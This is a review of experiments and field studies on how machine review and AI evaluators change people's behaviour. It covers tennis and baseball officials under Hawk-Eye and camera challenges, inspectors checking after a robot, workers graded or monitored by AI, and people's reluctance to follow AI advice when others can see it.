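### Why officials might prefer one mistake to the other

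A wrong "in" call is easy to correct. Play carries on, Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was out, and the challenger normally wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, which can't be resumed from where it was. The chair umpire then has to judge whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, and either awards the point or orders a replay. Players can dispute that decision too. Almog and colleagues think officials leaned towards "in" to avoid such arguments.

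Officials seem to have minded having an "out" call reversed more than having an "in" call reversed. On balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8 per cent of wrong "in" calls but only 21.6 per cent of wrong "out" calls, so an official who only wanted to be overturned less often would have leaned towards "out". If the two mistakes mattered equally to officials before review, leaning towards "in" makes sense only if having an "out" call reversed was at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as having an "in" call reversed (33.8 ÷ 21.6).

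Officials may also have been thinking of the match rather than themselves. If a machine can fully correct one kind of mistake but only partly correct the other, a conscientious official should prefer to risk the first, so the shift would have been sensible. Or officials may have learned from Hawk-Eye that they were calling too many balls out. Before review, they made 8.3 wrong "out" calls and 5.6 wrong "in" calls per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line. Under review, the two kinds of mistake were about equally common.

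Officials' reactions to being overturned give some support to the first explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, officials were more likely to make the opposite call on later close balls in the same match. The response was larger after a reversed "out" call than after a reversed "in" call, by 8.9 points per reversal, as we would expect if officials found reversed "out" calls more troublesome. But players choose when to challenge, so matches with many reversals of one kind may differ from others in ways that also affect the officials' calls.

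### Did officials become careless?

On balls within 100 mm of the line, officials' original calls were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often under review. The standard error is 0.8 points, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that officials became less accurate overall. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the study's 2024 conference version reported that review reduced errors on close calls. The study's November 2026 version does not claim this for the overall figure.

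The effect differed between rallies and serves. During rallies, when balls averaged 83 km/h, officials' error rate fell by 2.3 percentage points under review, although this result too is only borderline statistically significant. On serves, which averaged 150 km/h, the overall error rate did not change, but it rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32 per cent, on serves within 20 mm of the line. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the rise, because officials made fewer mistakes on serves that landed 20 to 100 mm from the line. More attention may help with slower balls but do little for the fastest and closest ones, where an official is partly guessing and a shift in criterion has the most effect.

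The raw counts show how the changes in officials' calls combined with Hawk-Eye's corrections.

| Per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Under review, original calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Left uncorrected | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Errors in the final calls fell by 4.9 per 100. Corrections account for about 70 per cent of that fall, and the rest came from officials making fewer mistakes in the first place.

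An organisation that tested a review system on its old decisions would miss how people change their decisions once they can be overruled. Applying the tennis correction rates to the mistakes officials made before review predicts a fall of only 3.7 errors per 100 calls (0.338 × 5.61 + 0.216 × 8.28). Almog and colleagues show that such a test can also overstate the system's value. Under actual review, 1.6 fewer wrong "out" calls per 100 went uncorrected than predicted, but 0.4 more wrong "in" calls did. If a wrong "in" call did more than four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the system would be worth less than the test suggested. Tennis errors are probably not that unequal, but in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is much worse than a false alarm, a small rise in missed tumours could outweigh a larger fall in false alarms.

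Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and almost all the matches without it took place before those with it, so something else that changed in those years could have affected the calls. A leading tennis official told Almog and colleagues that neither training nor the pool of umpires had changed substantially, and that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. When the researchers compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the 14.5-point difference between the two sides of the line shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

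The study also had no matches in which a person reviewed the calls, so officials may have been responding to public correction in general, whether it came from a person or a machine. But a human reviewer could hardly have matched Hawk-Eye's speed and accuracy, so for line calls the practical choice was between machine review and very little review.

### Balls and strikes in baseball

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through an area called the strike zone, and a ball if it didn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge the call, and a camera system makes the final decision in public. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

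Lee and colleagues analysed 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to 2026, along with the 8,447 challenges that players made up to 24 August 2026. The system overturned 53.6 per cent of the challenged calls. Over the full season, it overturned nearly the same proportion, 5,686 of 10,557, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026).

This does not mean umpires were wrong half the time, because players challenge calls they already suspect. Many wrong calls were also not reviewed. Even when a call was wrong by one to three inches and a challenge was available, batters challenged only about 19 to 30 per cent of the calls that went against them, and the fielding side 31 to 65 per cent.

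In 2026, umpires called a smaller strike zone. For each edge of the zone, Lee and colleagues estimated the point at which umpires switched from mostly calling balls to mostly calling strikes, and how abrupt the switch was. At the bottom and on both sides, the switching point moved inwards by more than the trend of the previous 11 seasons predicted. The switch was about as abrupt as the trend predicted. Umpires had therefore changed their criterion for calling a strike, but their ability to tell balls from strikes had not improved beyond the trend.

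Review may not have caused this, because the league redefined the strike zone in the same season. The traditional zone was a three-dimensional space above home plate whose height depended on the batter's stance. The new one is a flat rectangle 17 inches wide that extends from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the new rectangle and adjusted statistically for the old definition. But both changes reached all umpires at once, so no adjustment can fully separate their effects.

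The redefinition also makes the apparent improvement in accuracy harder to interpret. In 2026, umpires called strikes on 25.0 per cent of four-seam fastballs that were outside the new rectangle but within three inches of an edge, compared with an average of 41.9 per cent in earlier seasons. Some of those earlier strikes may have been correct by the definition of the time. For four-seam fastballs inside the rectangle and equally close to an edge, the share called balls was almost the same, at 15.4 per cent in 2026 and 15.3 per cent in earlier seasons.

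Fear of being overturned probably doesn't explain the smaller zone by itself. The fielding side challenged more often than batters did, and its catchers won 59 per cent of their challenges, compared with 49 per cent for batters. An umpire who was unsure about a pitch and wanted to avoid a reversal therefore had some reason to call a strike. That pressure can't explain why umpires called fewer strikes near the edges, whereas adjusting to the new rectangle can. Uneven pressure from challenges may still have affected calls within games. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught*, which found that it can shift umpires' thresholds during a game.

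Review, or the clearer definition that came with it, may also have reduced favouritism. Before 2026, umpires generally called a smaller strike zone for batters who had been All-Stars than for other batters, which made them harder to strike out. That difference narrowed in 2026. Umpires still called a wider zone with three balls and no strikes than with no balls and two strikes, so review did not remove every influence unrelated to where the pitch went.

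### After an overturned call

The redefinition matters less for comparisons within a single game, because the zone stayed the same all season. Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls after a challenge that overturned a call with those after a challenge that upheld one. When the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a wider zone at that edge for the rest of the game. When it changed a strike to a ball, the umpire seemed to call a narrower zone there, but this could be chance. The other three edges did not detectably move, so umpires were responding to the specific mistake rather than becoming stricter or more lenient in general.

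The adjustment was short-lived. Lee and colleagues detected neither shift at the start of each umpire's next game, before the system had overturned any call in it. Their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a smaller lasting effect.

The effect of an overturned call faded quickly, which fits temporary caution better than learning. Umpires may have wanted to avoid making the same mistake twice in front of the same crowd. If each overturned call had taught them where the edge of the zone was in their first season with it, they should have remembered that in the next game. Lee and colleagues couldn't test this explanation directly, and overturned and upheld challenges may have differed in other ways, since players chose which calls to contest.

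In both sports, the review system left many mistakes uncorrected. In tennis, Hawk-Eye corrected fewer than a third of the wrong calls near the line, because players didn't challenge most of them. An official who relaxed would have let many errors stand in front of crowds and television viewers. We can therefore learn little from the two studies about what people would do if a program quietly checked every decision and fixed nearly every mistake.

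### Circuit boards that a robot has already checked

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people put in less effort when they share an inspection task with a machine. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked components, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except where the student moved a small window over it, so the researchers could record how much of the board each student examined and for how long.

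About half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that an industrial robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks on the defects it had found, and they had to look for any it had missed. The researchers had placed the marks themselves. They marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session but left five unmarked in the last quarter. Students who believed the robot had inspected the boards found 3.3 of these five defects on average, and those who worked alone found 4.2.

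This did not show up in the recorded measures of effort. Both groups uncovered roughly 90 per cent of each board and took about the same time, and their ratings of their own effort and responsibility did not differ significantly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept moving the window over the board but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, an employer could not detect the problem by logging how long inspectors spend on each item.

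The result is based on only five defects and 42 people. The p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which tests only for worse performance with the robot. A two-sided test would have given about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear, even when nobody else has checked. Students who worked alone had 96 defects to find, which gave them plenty of practice and a reason to stay alert. Those with the robot had only five that it had not already marked, all near the end. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some students working alone a set of boards with only five defects. If they missed as many as the students with the robot did, rarity would be enough to explain the result.

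An employer would have a problem in either case, since a reliable machine that checks first always leaves few defects for the person to find. But the remedy depends on the cause. If people relax because they trust the robot, reminding them that it makes mistakes might help. If they miss defects because defects are rare, planting extra ones might work better, as airports already do by inserting fake threats into X-ray images of bags.

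### Why the order of checking matters

The students' lapses in the circuit-board experiment are compatible with the officials' steady accuracy. The experiment is often relevant to worries about safety nets, but it tested a check that came before the person's decision. The robot's marks gave students information about each board, and its good record gave them reason to expect that an unmarked board had no defects, so searching hard would usually have gained them nothing. An official whose call may be reviewed must judge the ball before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, and any mistake that comes to light will be the official's own.

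*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) directly compared inspecting first with inspecting second, but with human partners instead of an AI. Participants searched mammogram-like images for a hidden letter E, either alone or believing they were the first or second of two inspectors.

In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector did not see what the first had marked. First inspectors knew that someone would search the same images after them, yet they spent about as long on each image as people working alone. They found 4.5 of every nine targets, compared with 3.6 for people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

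In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were accurate for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped.

| Second experiment | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter (of 9) | False alarms in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
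| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

First inspectors, who knew that a partner would see their marks, searched for significantly longer than second inspectors. They also searched for longer than people working alone, but that difference was not quite significant. This fits the prediction that people take more care when someone will check their work later. Second inspectors searched for only slightly less time than people working alone, so there is only weak evidence that an earlier check made them lazy. They raised fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of targets they found.

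Other experiments that Cymek reviews had similar results. People who inspected images of copper parts found as many flaws when they expected a second inspection as when they worked alone. In a simulated chemical plant, participants had to do several tasks at once. Second inspectors who saw the results of a very reliable partner cut their checking substantially, but first inspectors did not. A heavy workload may therefore make it more tempting to rely on an earlier check.

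These experiments were small (Cymek's had about 20 people per group), so they could easily have missed a moderate drop in effort among first inspectors. The first inspectors also had no reason to think the next person was better than they were. People might relax more if they expected a nearly perfect program to check their work, especially if it corrected their mistakes without telling anyone.

A hospital that uses both a radiologist and a program to read mammograms can choose which goes first, and whether the radiologist sees the program's marks. Hiding the marks until the radiologist has finished would protect the radiologist's independent judgement, but Cymek's results suggest that the benefit may be small. In the last quarter of the session, the two inspectors together found 70 per cent of the targets when the second could not see the first's marks, and 67 per cent when the second could.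 People working alone found roughly 40 per cent.

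## Do people work differently when an AI grades or watches them instead of a person?

The studies of tennis and baseball officials had no human reviewers for comparison, so they can't show whether it matters that the observer is a machine. To find out, researchers have to give people the same work and change only whether a person or a machine observes it.

### Captions for ChatGPT or for a graduate student

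Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told 105 randomly chosen workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions, and the other 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. The grader would judge how interesting, effortful and accurate each caption was, and every caption in the top 30 per cent for its photograph earned a dollar. Because the number of bonuses was fixed, expecting a lenient grader gave workers no reason to try less hard.

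Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions from both groups, so the researchers could compare the groups by the same standards.

| | Expected a graduate student | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from the students (0 to 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |
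| Average grade from ChatGPT (0 to 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |

People who expected ChatGPT to evaluate their captions wrote more in less time than people who expected a human evaluator. They saved time by pasting text. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long to write, and once Almog and colleagues accounted for pasting, the groups took about the same time.

Which group wrote better captions depends on whether we adjust for length. The students graded the ChatGPT group 0.10 points higher, but they also gave about one extra point per 100 characters. The ChatGPT group's captions were 22 characters longer, which accounts for about 0.22 points, so adjusting for length turns the group's lead into a deficit of about 0.12. Almog and colleagues estimate that, at equal length, captions written for ChatGPT were worse by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation, depending on the grader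 and the grading method.

That adjustment is fair if the extra characters were padding. If they were useful detail, it penalises people for work they did, and an employer who shared the students' tastes would have been slightly better off telling everyone that ChatGPT would grade them. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the people who wrote for it, with or without the adjustment.

People may have taken less care when ChatGPT graded them because its approval meant less to them. When asked how happy a high score from their grader made them, apart from the money, they gave an average rating of 4.09 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 4.41 for a person. An employer might still accept somewhat worse work to save money. Grading all the captions cost $6,480 with the students, compared with $11.67 and a day of programming with ChatGPT.

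### More help from outside tools

The pasting result is the only one in the experiment that bears on how much people rely on AI. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's caption round after round is letting an AI decide what they submit. The share of captions with pasted text was 9.7 percentage points higher when people expected ChatGPT to grade them, almost double the share in the other group.

But Almog and colleagues' web page recorded only whether a person had pasted text, not where the text came from. It could have been a chatbot's caption or a sentence the person had drafted elsewhere. The page also missed anyone who read a chatbot's answer and typed it out.

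To check whether pasted text came from language models, Almog and colleagues asked people at the end whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and 13 of the 208 said yes. They then offered a dollar to anyone who could correctly predict whether AI-detection software would flag any of their captions, and 29 people predicted that it would. Those 29 included half of the 26 people who had pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, so much of the pasted text probably did come from language models. Another 13 of the 29 had never pasted anything. Almog and colleagues report that these predictions also showed more AI use in the group that expected ChatGPT.

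We calculate that 26 people produced about three quarters of all pasted captions, and that the gap between the groups is equivalent to about ten extra people pasting every time. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, seems to have been calculated with every caption as a separate observation. Treating each person as one observation would put it much nearer the usual 0.05 threshold, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

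The experiment also had no group whose work went ungraded, so expecting ChatGPT to grade them may have encouraged people to use AI, or expecting a human grader may have discouraged them, even though the grader would see only the finished caption. The second explanation fits *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), which reports that workers relied on AI less when a human evaluator could see them doing so.

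More reliance is not necessarily overreliance. The students gave pasted captions higher grades, so getting help may have been wise. The experiment also can't show whether an AI grader makes people better or worse at telling good advice from bad, because nobody received a recommendation to accept or reject.

### Two opposite findings about autonomy

Psychologists have also compared how being watched by software and by a person affects people's autonomy, their sense of being free to choose how they act. Two sets of experiments reached opposite conclusions.

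*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments. In the first, 107 people recalled being monitored by an AI and by a person. They remembered feeling less autonomy and a stronger desire to resist when the AI monitored them.

The next two experiments measured behaviour. Students on a video call brainstormed ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly watched. The feed was just an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, the observer told the group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for one part of the park.

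In the first version, with 157 students, those monitored by the supposed AI listed an average of 6.1 attractions, and those monitored by the assistant listed 8.4. When invited to comment on the study, 30.9 per cent of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group. However, the assistant had entered the virtual room and spoken to the students, while the AI had sent a written message. In the second version, with 117 students, both observers sent the same written message and stayed on the call throughout. The gap was smaller, with averages of 6.2 attractions in the AI group and 7.7 in the assistant group.

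How much autonomy students felt predicted whether they complained but not how many ideas they had, which does not support Schlund and Zitek's expectation that students would produce less to regain control. The supposed AI may instead have distracted or unsettled them. Because the observer told students to produce more ideas, the result is weak evidence that people comply less readily with such an instruction when it comes from an AI. However, the instruction was not advice that could be right or wrong, and a student who ran out of ideas was not rejecting it.

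Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, report five experiments in which people preferred to be tracked by software rather than by a person. In the first, 117 students chose which version of an app would track them during a practice test, expecting to take the test with the version they picked. One version used an algorithm to analyse their behaviour and the other used a human analyst. The students had read that both versions raised performance by the same amount, and 79.4 per cent chose the algorithm.

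The other four experiments collected opinions about imagined jobs. In one, 215 business students rated two job offers that differed only in whether an algorithm or a person analysed data from a badge that tracked employees' social interactions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their likelihood of accepting averaged 3.54 with the algorithm and 2.66 with the person. With the algorithm, they expected to worry less about being judged and, as a result, to feel more autonomy. None of the five experiments examined whether people followed an AI's advice.

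### Does the purpose of tracking explain the conflict?

Schlund and Zitek suggest that people dislike algorithmic surveillance when it is used to judge them but not when it is used to help them improve. An algorithm that only gives feedback spares people the embarrassment of being watched by another person. When an algorithm decides their bonus, they may fear that it will misinterpret what they were doing and that nobody will hear their explanation.

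Both pairs of researchers tested how much the purpose of monitoring matters. In Schlund and Zitek's fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls, either to evaluate them or to give them feedback to help them develop. In Raveendhran and Fast's third experiment, 1,101 employed adults imagined wearing a badge whose data the company would use either for personnel decisions or only for the wearer's development. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

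| Rating | Purpose | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (Schlund and Zitek) | Judging | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| | Informing | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Intention to quit (Schlund and Zitek) | Judging | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| | Informing | 4.34 | 4.55 |
| Willingness to accept tracking (Raveendhran and Fast) | Judging | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| | Informing | 3.28 | 2.81 |

Schlund and Zitek's results fit their explanation. People felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person when the monitoring was meant to judge them, but this difference disappeared when it was meant to inform them. The results for quitting follow the same pattern, though the difference when the purpose was to judge could be due to chance.

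If purpose explained the conflict, Raveendhran and Fast's participants should have preferred the person when the data affected personnel decisions, but they still preferred the algorithm, by 0.32 points. Their preference was slightly stronger when the data served only to inform, at 0.47 points, but the difference between the two is well within chance. Purpose does matter, since people in both experiments disliked being judged more than being informed, but it doesn't explain why one group preferred the algorithm as a judge and the other preferred the person.

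The results may also differ because the experiments compared different things. In the badge experiment, a device recorded employees' social interactions in both versions, and the human version added a person who analysed the data. In the call centre, the human version was a person listening to some sales calls, as many call centres have long done. People may prefer software alone to software plus a colleague who reads the records, but still prefer an ordinary supervisor to software. An experiment could test this by varying both who observes and how much they see.

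Experience may also matter, since an algorithm might seem less threatening before it has criticized someone's work. The brainstorming students had just received criticism from the supposed AI, whereas most of Raveendhran and Fast's participants only imagined being tracked.

Even tracking that only informed people was not well liked. The most popular version of the badge scored 3.28, below the midpoint of the scale. In another of Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, 82.4 per cent of people liked an imagined job without monitoring, compared with 47.4 per cent when it had algorithmic tracking and about 41 per cent when it had human tracking.

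A survey of people who already work under algorithmic surveillance supports the idea that they fear being judged without context. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers in three waves. Workers who perceived more surveillance reported less trust, less fairness and more concern about privacy. These perceptions predicted whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. The links with trust and fairness were stronger among workers who felt that the system judged their work out of context.

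The survey measured perceptions and intentions. Workers who already distrusted a platform may also have noticed its surveillance more. "Compliance" here means going along with being monitored, which a worker could do while rejecting every recommendation the software makes, so the survey does not directly measure whether workers follow AI advice.

### Effort for an AI evaluator

In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) measured effort in a larger experiment. They recruited 1,491 volunteers to write messages encouraging people to donate to a food bank. They told some volunteers that an AI would evaluate their message and others that a group of people would. Some volunteers in both conditions could also earn money for good ratings.

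On average, AI evaluation had no clear effect on how long people wrote. People typically wrote for about five minutes. AI evaluation reduced this by 23 seconds among those who could earn money and by 7 seconds among those who could not, but either difference could be due to chance. The researchers had also planned in advance to look separately at the half of the sample who cared less about food shortages. In this group, AI evaluation cut writing time by 36 to 40 seconds (12 to 14 per cent), whether or not people could earn money. It had no detectable effect on people who cared more.

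Writing time is a behavioural but imperfect measure of effort. In the caption experiment, people spent less time largely because they pasted text, and volunteers who expected an AI evaluator might have done the same. Message quality offers some evidence against this. Among the less committed volunteers who could not earn money, AI evaluation lowered human readers' ratings of their messages by about 3.5 points out of 100. If those volunteers had used chatbots more, the ratings might have risen, as they did for pasted captions.

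The volunteers doubted that an AI could recognise a good message. On a scale from 0 to 10, unpaid volunteers rated its ability to do so about 1.1 points lower than others rated the human evaluators' ability. Such doubts could discourage people from working on a touching anecdote, but in Abel and colleagues' statistical analysis they explained only about a quarter of the drop in writing time among the less committed volunteers.

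Telling volunteers that the AI would look for sympathetic, relatable and emotionally powerful messages didn't help either. They believed it would reward such writing, but they didn't rate it as fairer or more effective, and they didn't spend any longer writing. Frequent AI users didn't respond any better to AI evaluation than other people did.

These doubts resemble mistrust of AI advice, but they are about the AI's ability to grade. A volunteer who doubts that software can judge an emotional appeal may still accept its advice on spelling. The experiment gave people no advice, so it didn't test whether those who doubted the AI's grading would also doubt its advice.

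### Lying to a machine

People might also be less honest with a machine because it won't think badly of them. Protte and Mir Djawadi tested this with 170 students in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). Each student drew a numbered card in private and reported the number. One student per session won 15 euros times the number they reported, so claiming a 6 after drawing a 2 would raise the prize from 30 euros to 90. The researchers had secretly made 95 of the 100 cards a 2, so they could identify nearly every lie.

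Either the experimenter or a computer program could then check the winner's report. Bigger numbers were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. A student who drew a 2 faced a 20 per cent chance of a penalty for claiming a 4 and a 40 per cent chance for claiming a 6. The penalty cut the prize to 15 euros, but claiming a 6 still paid best on average, at 60 euros, compared with 51 for claiming a 4 and 30 for telling the truth. The same rules applied in all ten sessions, but the researchers explained them in six and kept them hidden in the other four.

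| | Person checks, rules known | Machine checks, rules known | Person checks, rules hidden | Machine checks, rules hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 52.1% | 51.2% | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| Told a smaller lie | 35.4% | 39.0% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| Told the biggest possible lie | 12.5% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 47.4% |

Students were more than twice as likely to tell the biggest possible lie to a machine as to a person when the rules were hidden, but it made no difference who checked when they knew the rules. The share who lied at all did not differ significantly between the groups.

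Protte and Mir Djawadi's main test compared the size of lies among liars only, which left 17 students facing a person and 22 facing a machine. We avoided that selection by comparing the share of all students who told the biggest lie, and calculated a p-value of about 0.02. The result is suggestive, but each group had only about 40 students, and most of them won nothing that depended on their report.

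Most students regarded people as more prone to error than machines, so they did not seem to think a machine would be easier to fool. They also thought people were more likely to use discretion, so a student might hope that a human auditor would forgive a small exaggeration. If a machine makes no allowance for small lies, someone who has decided to lie may see no reason to keep the lie small. If that is right, an employer could discourage large lies by explaining how an automated check works, although students who knew the rules were no more likely to tell the truth.

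This experiment measured behaviour with money at stake, but the students received no advice. It is relevant to reliance only if people treat hidden AI use as something to lie about. The caption writers might have seen it that way, but they had no need to lie because nobody asked about tools until they had finished the work.

### Lower pay from an AI manager

In the experiments so far, people either responded worse to an AI observer or preferred one in advance. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found that people may also accept treatment from an AI that they would resent from a person. The experiment had 382 Minecraft players make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds while a manager watched through an avatar. After each round, the manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced,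 which paid 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

Human managers paid 29 cents a round on average, while an AI that followed rules about how quickly workers progressed paid 18 cents, about 40 per cent less. Its workers nevertheless rated their treatment as equally fair, and their motivation was not significantly lower. Workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the rating matched their opinion of themselves when the manager was human, but much less when it was the AI.

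Many workers may hardly have noticed the lower pay, because it meant missing a bonus they had not expected. The AI rated 88 per cent of performances intermediate, and 61 per cent of workers had described themselves that way. It was much less likely than human managers to rate people above their own estimate, but not clearly more likely to rate them below it. A second AI, which learned from crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos, did rate people below their own estimates more often. It paid 11 cents, and workers found it less fair and lost motivation.

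The pay was real, but workers rated fairness and their own motivation themselves, so the experiment shows more about what people said they would tolerate than about how hard they worked. The AI graded the workers but didn't give them recommendations about how to make a pickaxe.

In a fourth group, human managers set the rating after seeing the rule-based AI's recommendation. They rated 31 per cent of performances as advanced, compared with 46 per cent for managers without advice and 1 per cent for the AI alone. On average, they moved about a third of the way towards the AI, much as people do in other advice experiments. Dong and colleagues did not vary whether the managers were being watched, so we can't tell whether that would have made them follow the AI more or less.

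## Do people follow AI advice less when others can see it?

Software that gives advice can record how often each person follows it, and an employer, a colleague or a court may later read the record. The best evidence that monitoring changes reliance on AI comes from two experiments that varied only what the reader of the record would see. In both, people followed the AI less when someone would see how often they had followed it, and they got fewer answers right. Studies of radiologists and judges suggest the opposite. A professional who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may have more to explain than one who agreed with it.

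### A video call about AI use

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) paid 220 people to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. In each of 50 rounds, participants chose a category and then saw an AI's answer. If it differed from theirs, they could switch to it or keep their own. They knew the AI was right 85 per cent of the time. One randomly chosen round paid a $5 bonus if their final answer was correct, so their only financial incentive was to be accurate.

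All participants had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half of them also knew that the caller would go over how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The caller was a stranger with no influence over their pay, so they had only that person's opinion of them to worry about.

People who expected this review switched to the AI's answer in 39.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 44.0 per cent for the others. Their final answers were right 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80.9 per cent for the others.

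In Almog's study, people who expected the review switched to the AI's answer 4.5 fewer times per 100 rounds. An AI that is right 85 per cent of the time would have got about 3.8 of those 4.5 rounds right. Since accuracy fell by only 2.7 percentage points, people's own answers must have been right in about 1.1 of them, or 25 per cent.

The 25 per cent is inferred from the fall in accuracy. It assumes that the AI was as accurate on these images as on all the others, although an AI is usually less reliable when people disagree with it. We can avoid that assumption by using the average gain from switching among people who expected no review. Their 44.0 switches per 100 rounds raised the number of right answers from 46.8 to 80.9, a gain of 0.78 per switch. At that rate, giving up 4.5 switches at random would have led to about 3.5 fewer right answers. The actual fall was not much smaller, so people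 were probably not singling out the bad advice when they rejected more of it.

Embarrassment seems a likely reason. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected the review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 others. Those who expected the review were also less likely to agree strongly that they had made good use of the AI (38 people against 55), which suggests that some of them knew they were underusing it.

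The drop in switching came almost entirely from participants who were not white. Almog treats this as an exploratory result, and it involves only about 80 people. A larger experiment with the same task found no such difference, so the earlier result may well have been due to chance.

### Freelancers competing for more work

That larger experiment, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, added a financial stake. In July 2025 Almog used the online labour market Upwork to hire 450 freelancers in the United States with experience in data annotation or similar work. The job paid $10, and 30 per cent of the workers would get a second job at $20. A human-resources specialist would score everyone, and the scores would influence who was invited back.

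Workers were randomly divided into three groups of about 150, and each worker knew what the specialist would see. In the private group, the specialist would see only the percentage of final answers that were right. In the public group, the specialist would also see how often the worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's. The third group was also public, but these workers learned that the specialist had been assured that all candidates had passed a careful screening and had a good record on Upwork.

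For all three groups, the specialist was instructed to judge who would be most accurate in another session of the same task with the same AI. The workers knew this, so in principle they had no reason to hide their use of the AI.

| | Online study: no review | Online study: review | Freelancers: private | Freelancers: public (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% | 30.5% | 26.2% |
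| Switched when the AI disagreed | 78.7% | 71.8% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer right | 46.8% | 47.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer right | 80.9% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The freelancers switched 4.3 percentage points less often when others could see it (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 7.0), and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points (roughly 1.1 to 4.3). The effect did not fade over the 50 rounds and was similar across gender, ethnic group and freelancing experience.

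When others could see their reliance on the AI, workers seem to have become stricter about accepting its advice, but no better at judging whether it was right. The public groups spent about two seconds longer on their first answers than the private group, but those answers were not significantly more accurate. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right as often as the private group, but they were right less often when they kept their own. Almog also randomly cancelled 14 per cent of the private group's switches to match the public groups' switching rate. This lowered the average gain from the AI from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the public groups' actual gain of 20.3.

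With an AI this accurate, a stricter criterion reduced workers' accuracy. No worker alone beat the AI's 85 per cent, and every worker improved with its help. In the private group, 24.7 per cent of workers ended up more accurate than the AI, compared with 18.5 per cent in the public groups.

The reassurance did not help. Switching fell by 4.0 points in the public group without it and by 4.6 points in the group with it. Almog had expected it to help, reasoning that people worry less about what a single habit reveals when the observer already thinks well of them. In a later questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had used the AI less to try to meet them.

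### What the freelancers were afraid of

A choice at the end of the job hinted at what the workers thought their use of the AI would reveal. They learned that the company would leave public feedback on their Upwork profile, and they could pick one sentence for it that praised their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Workers in the public groups also learned that the feedback would include whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average.

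| Sentence chosen | Private | Public (both groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

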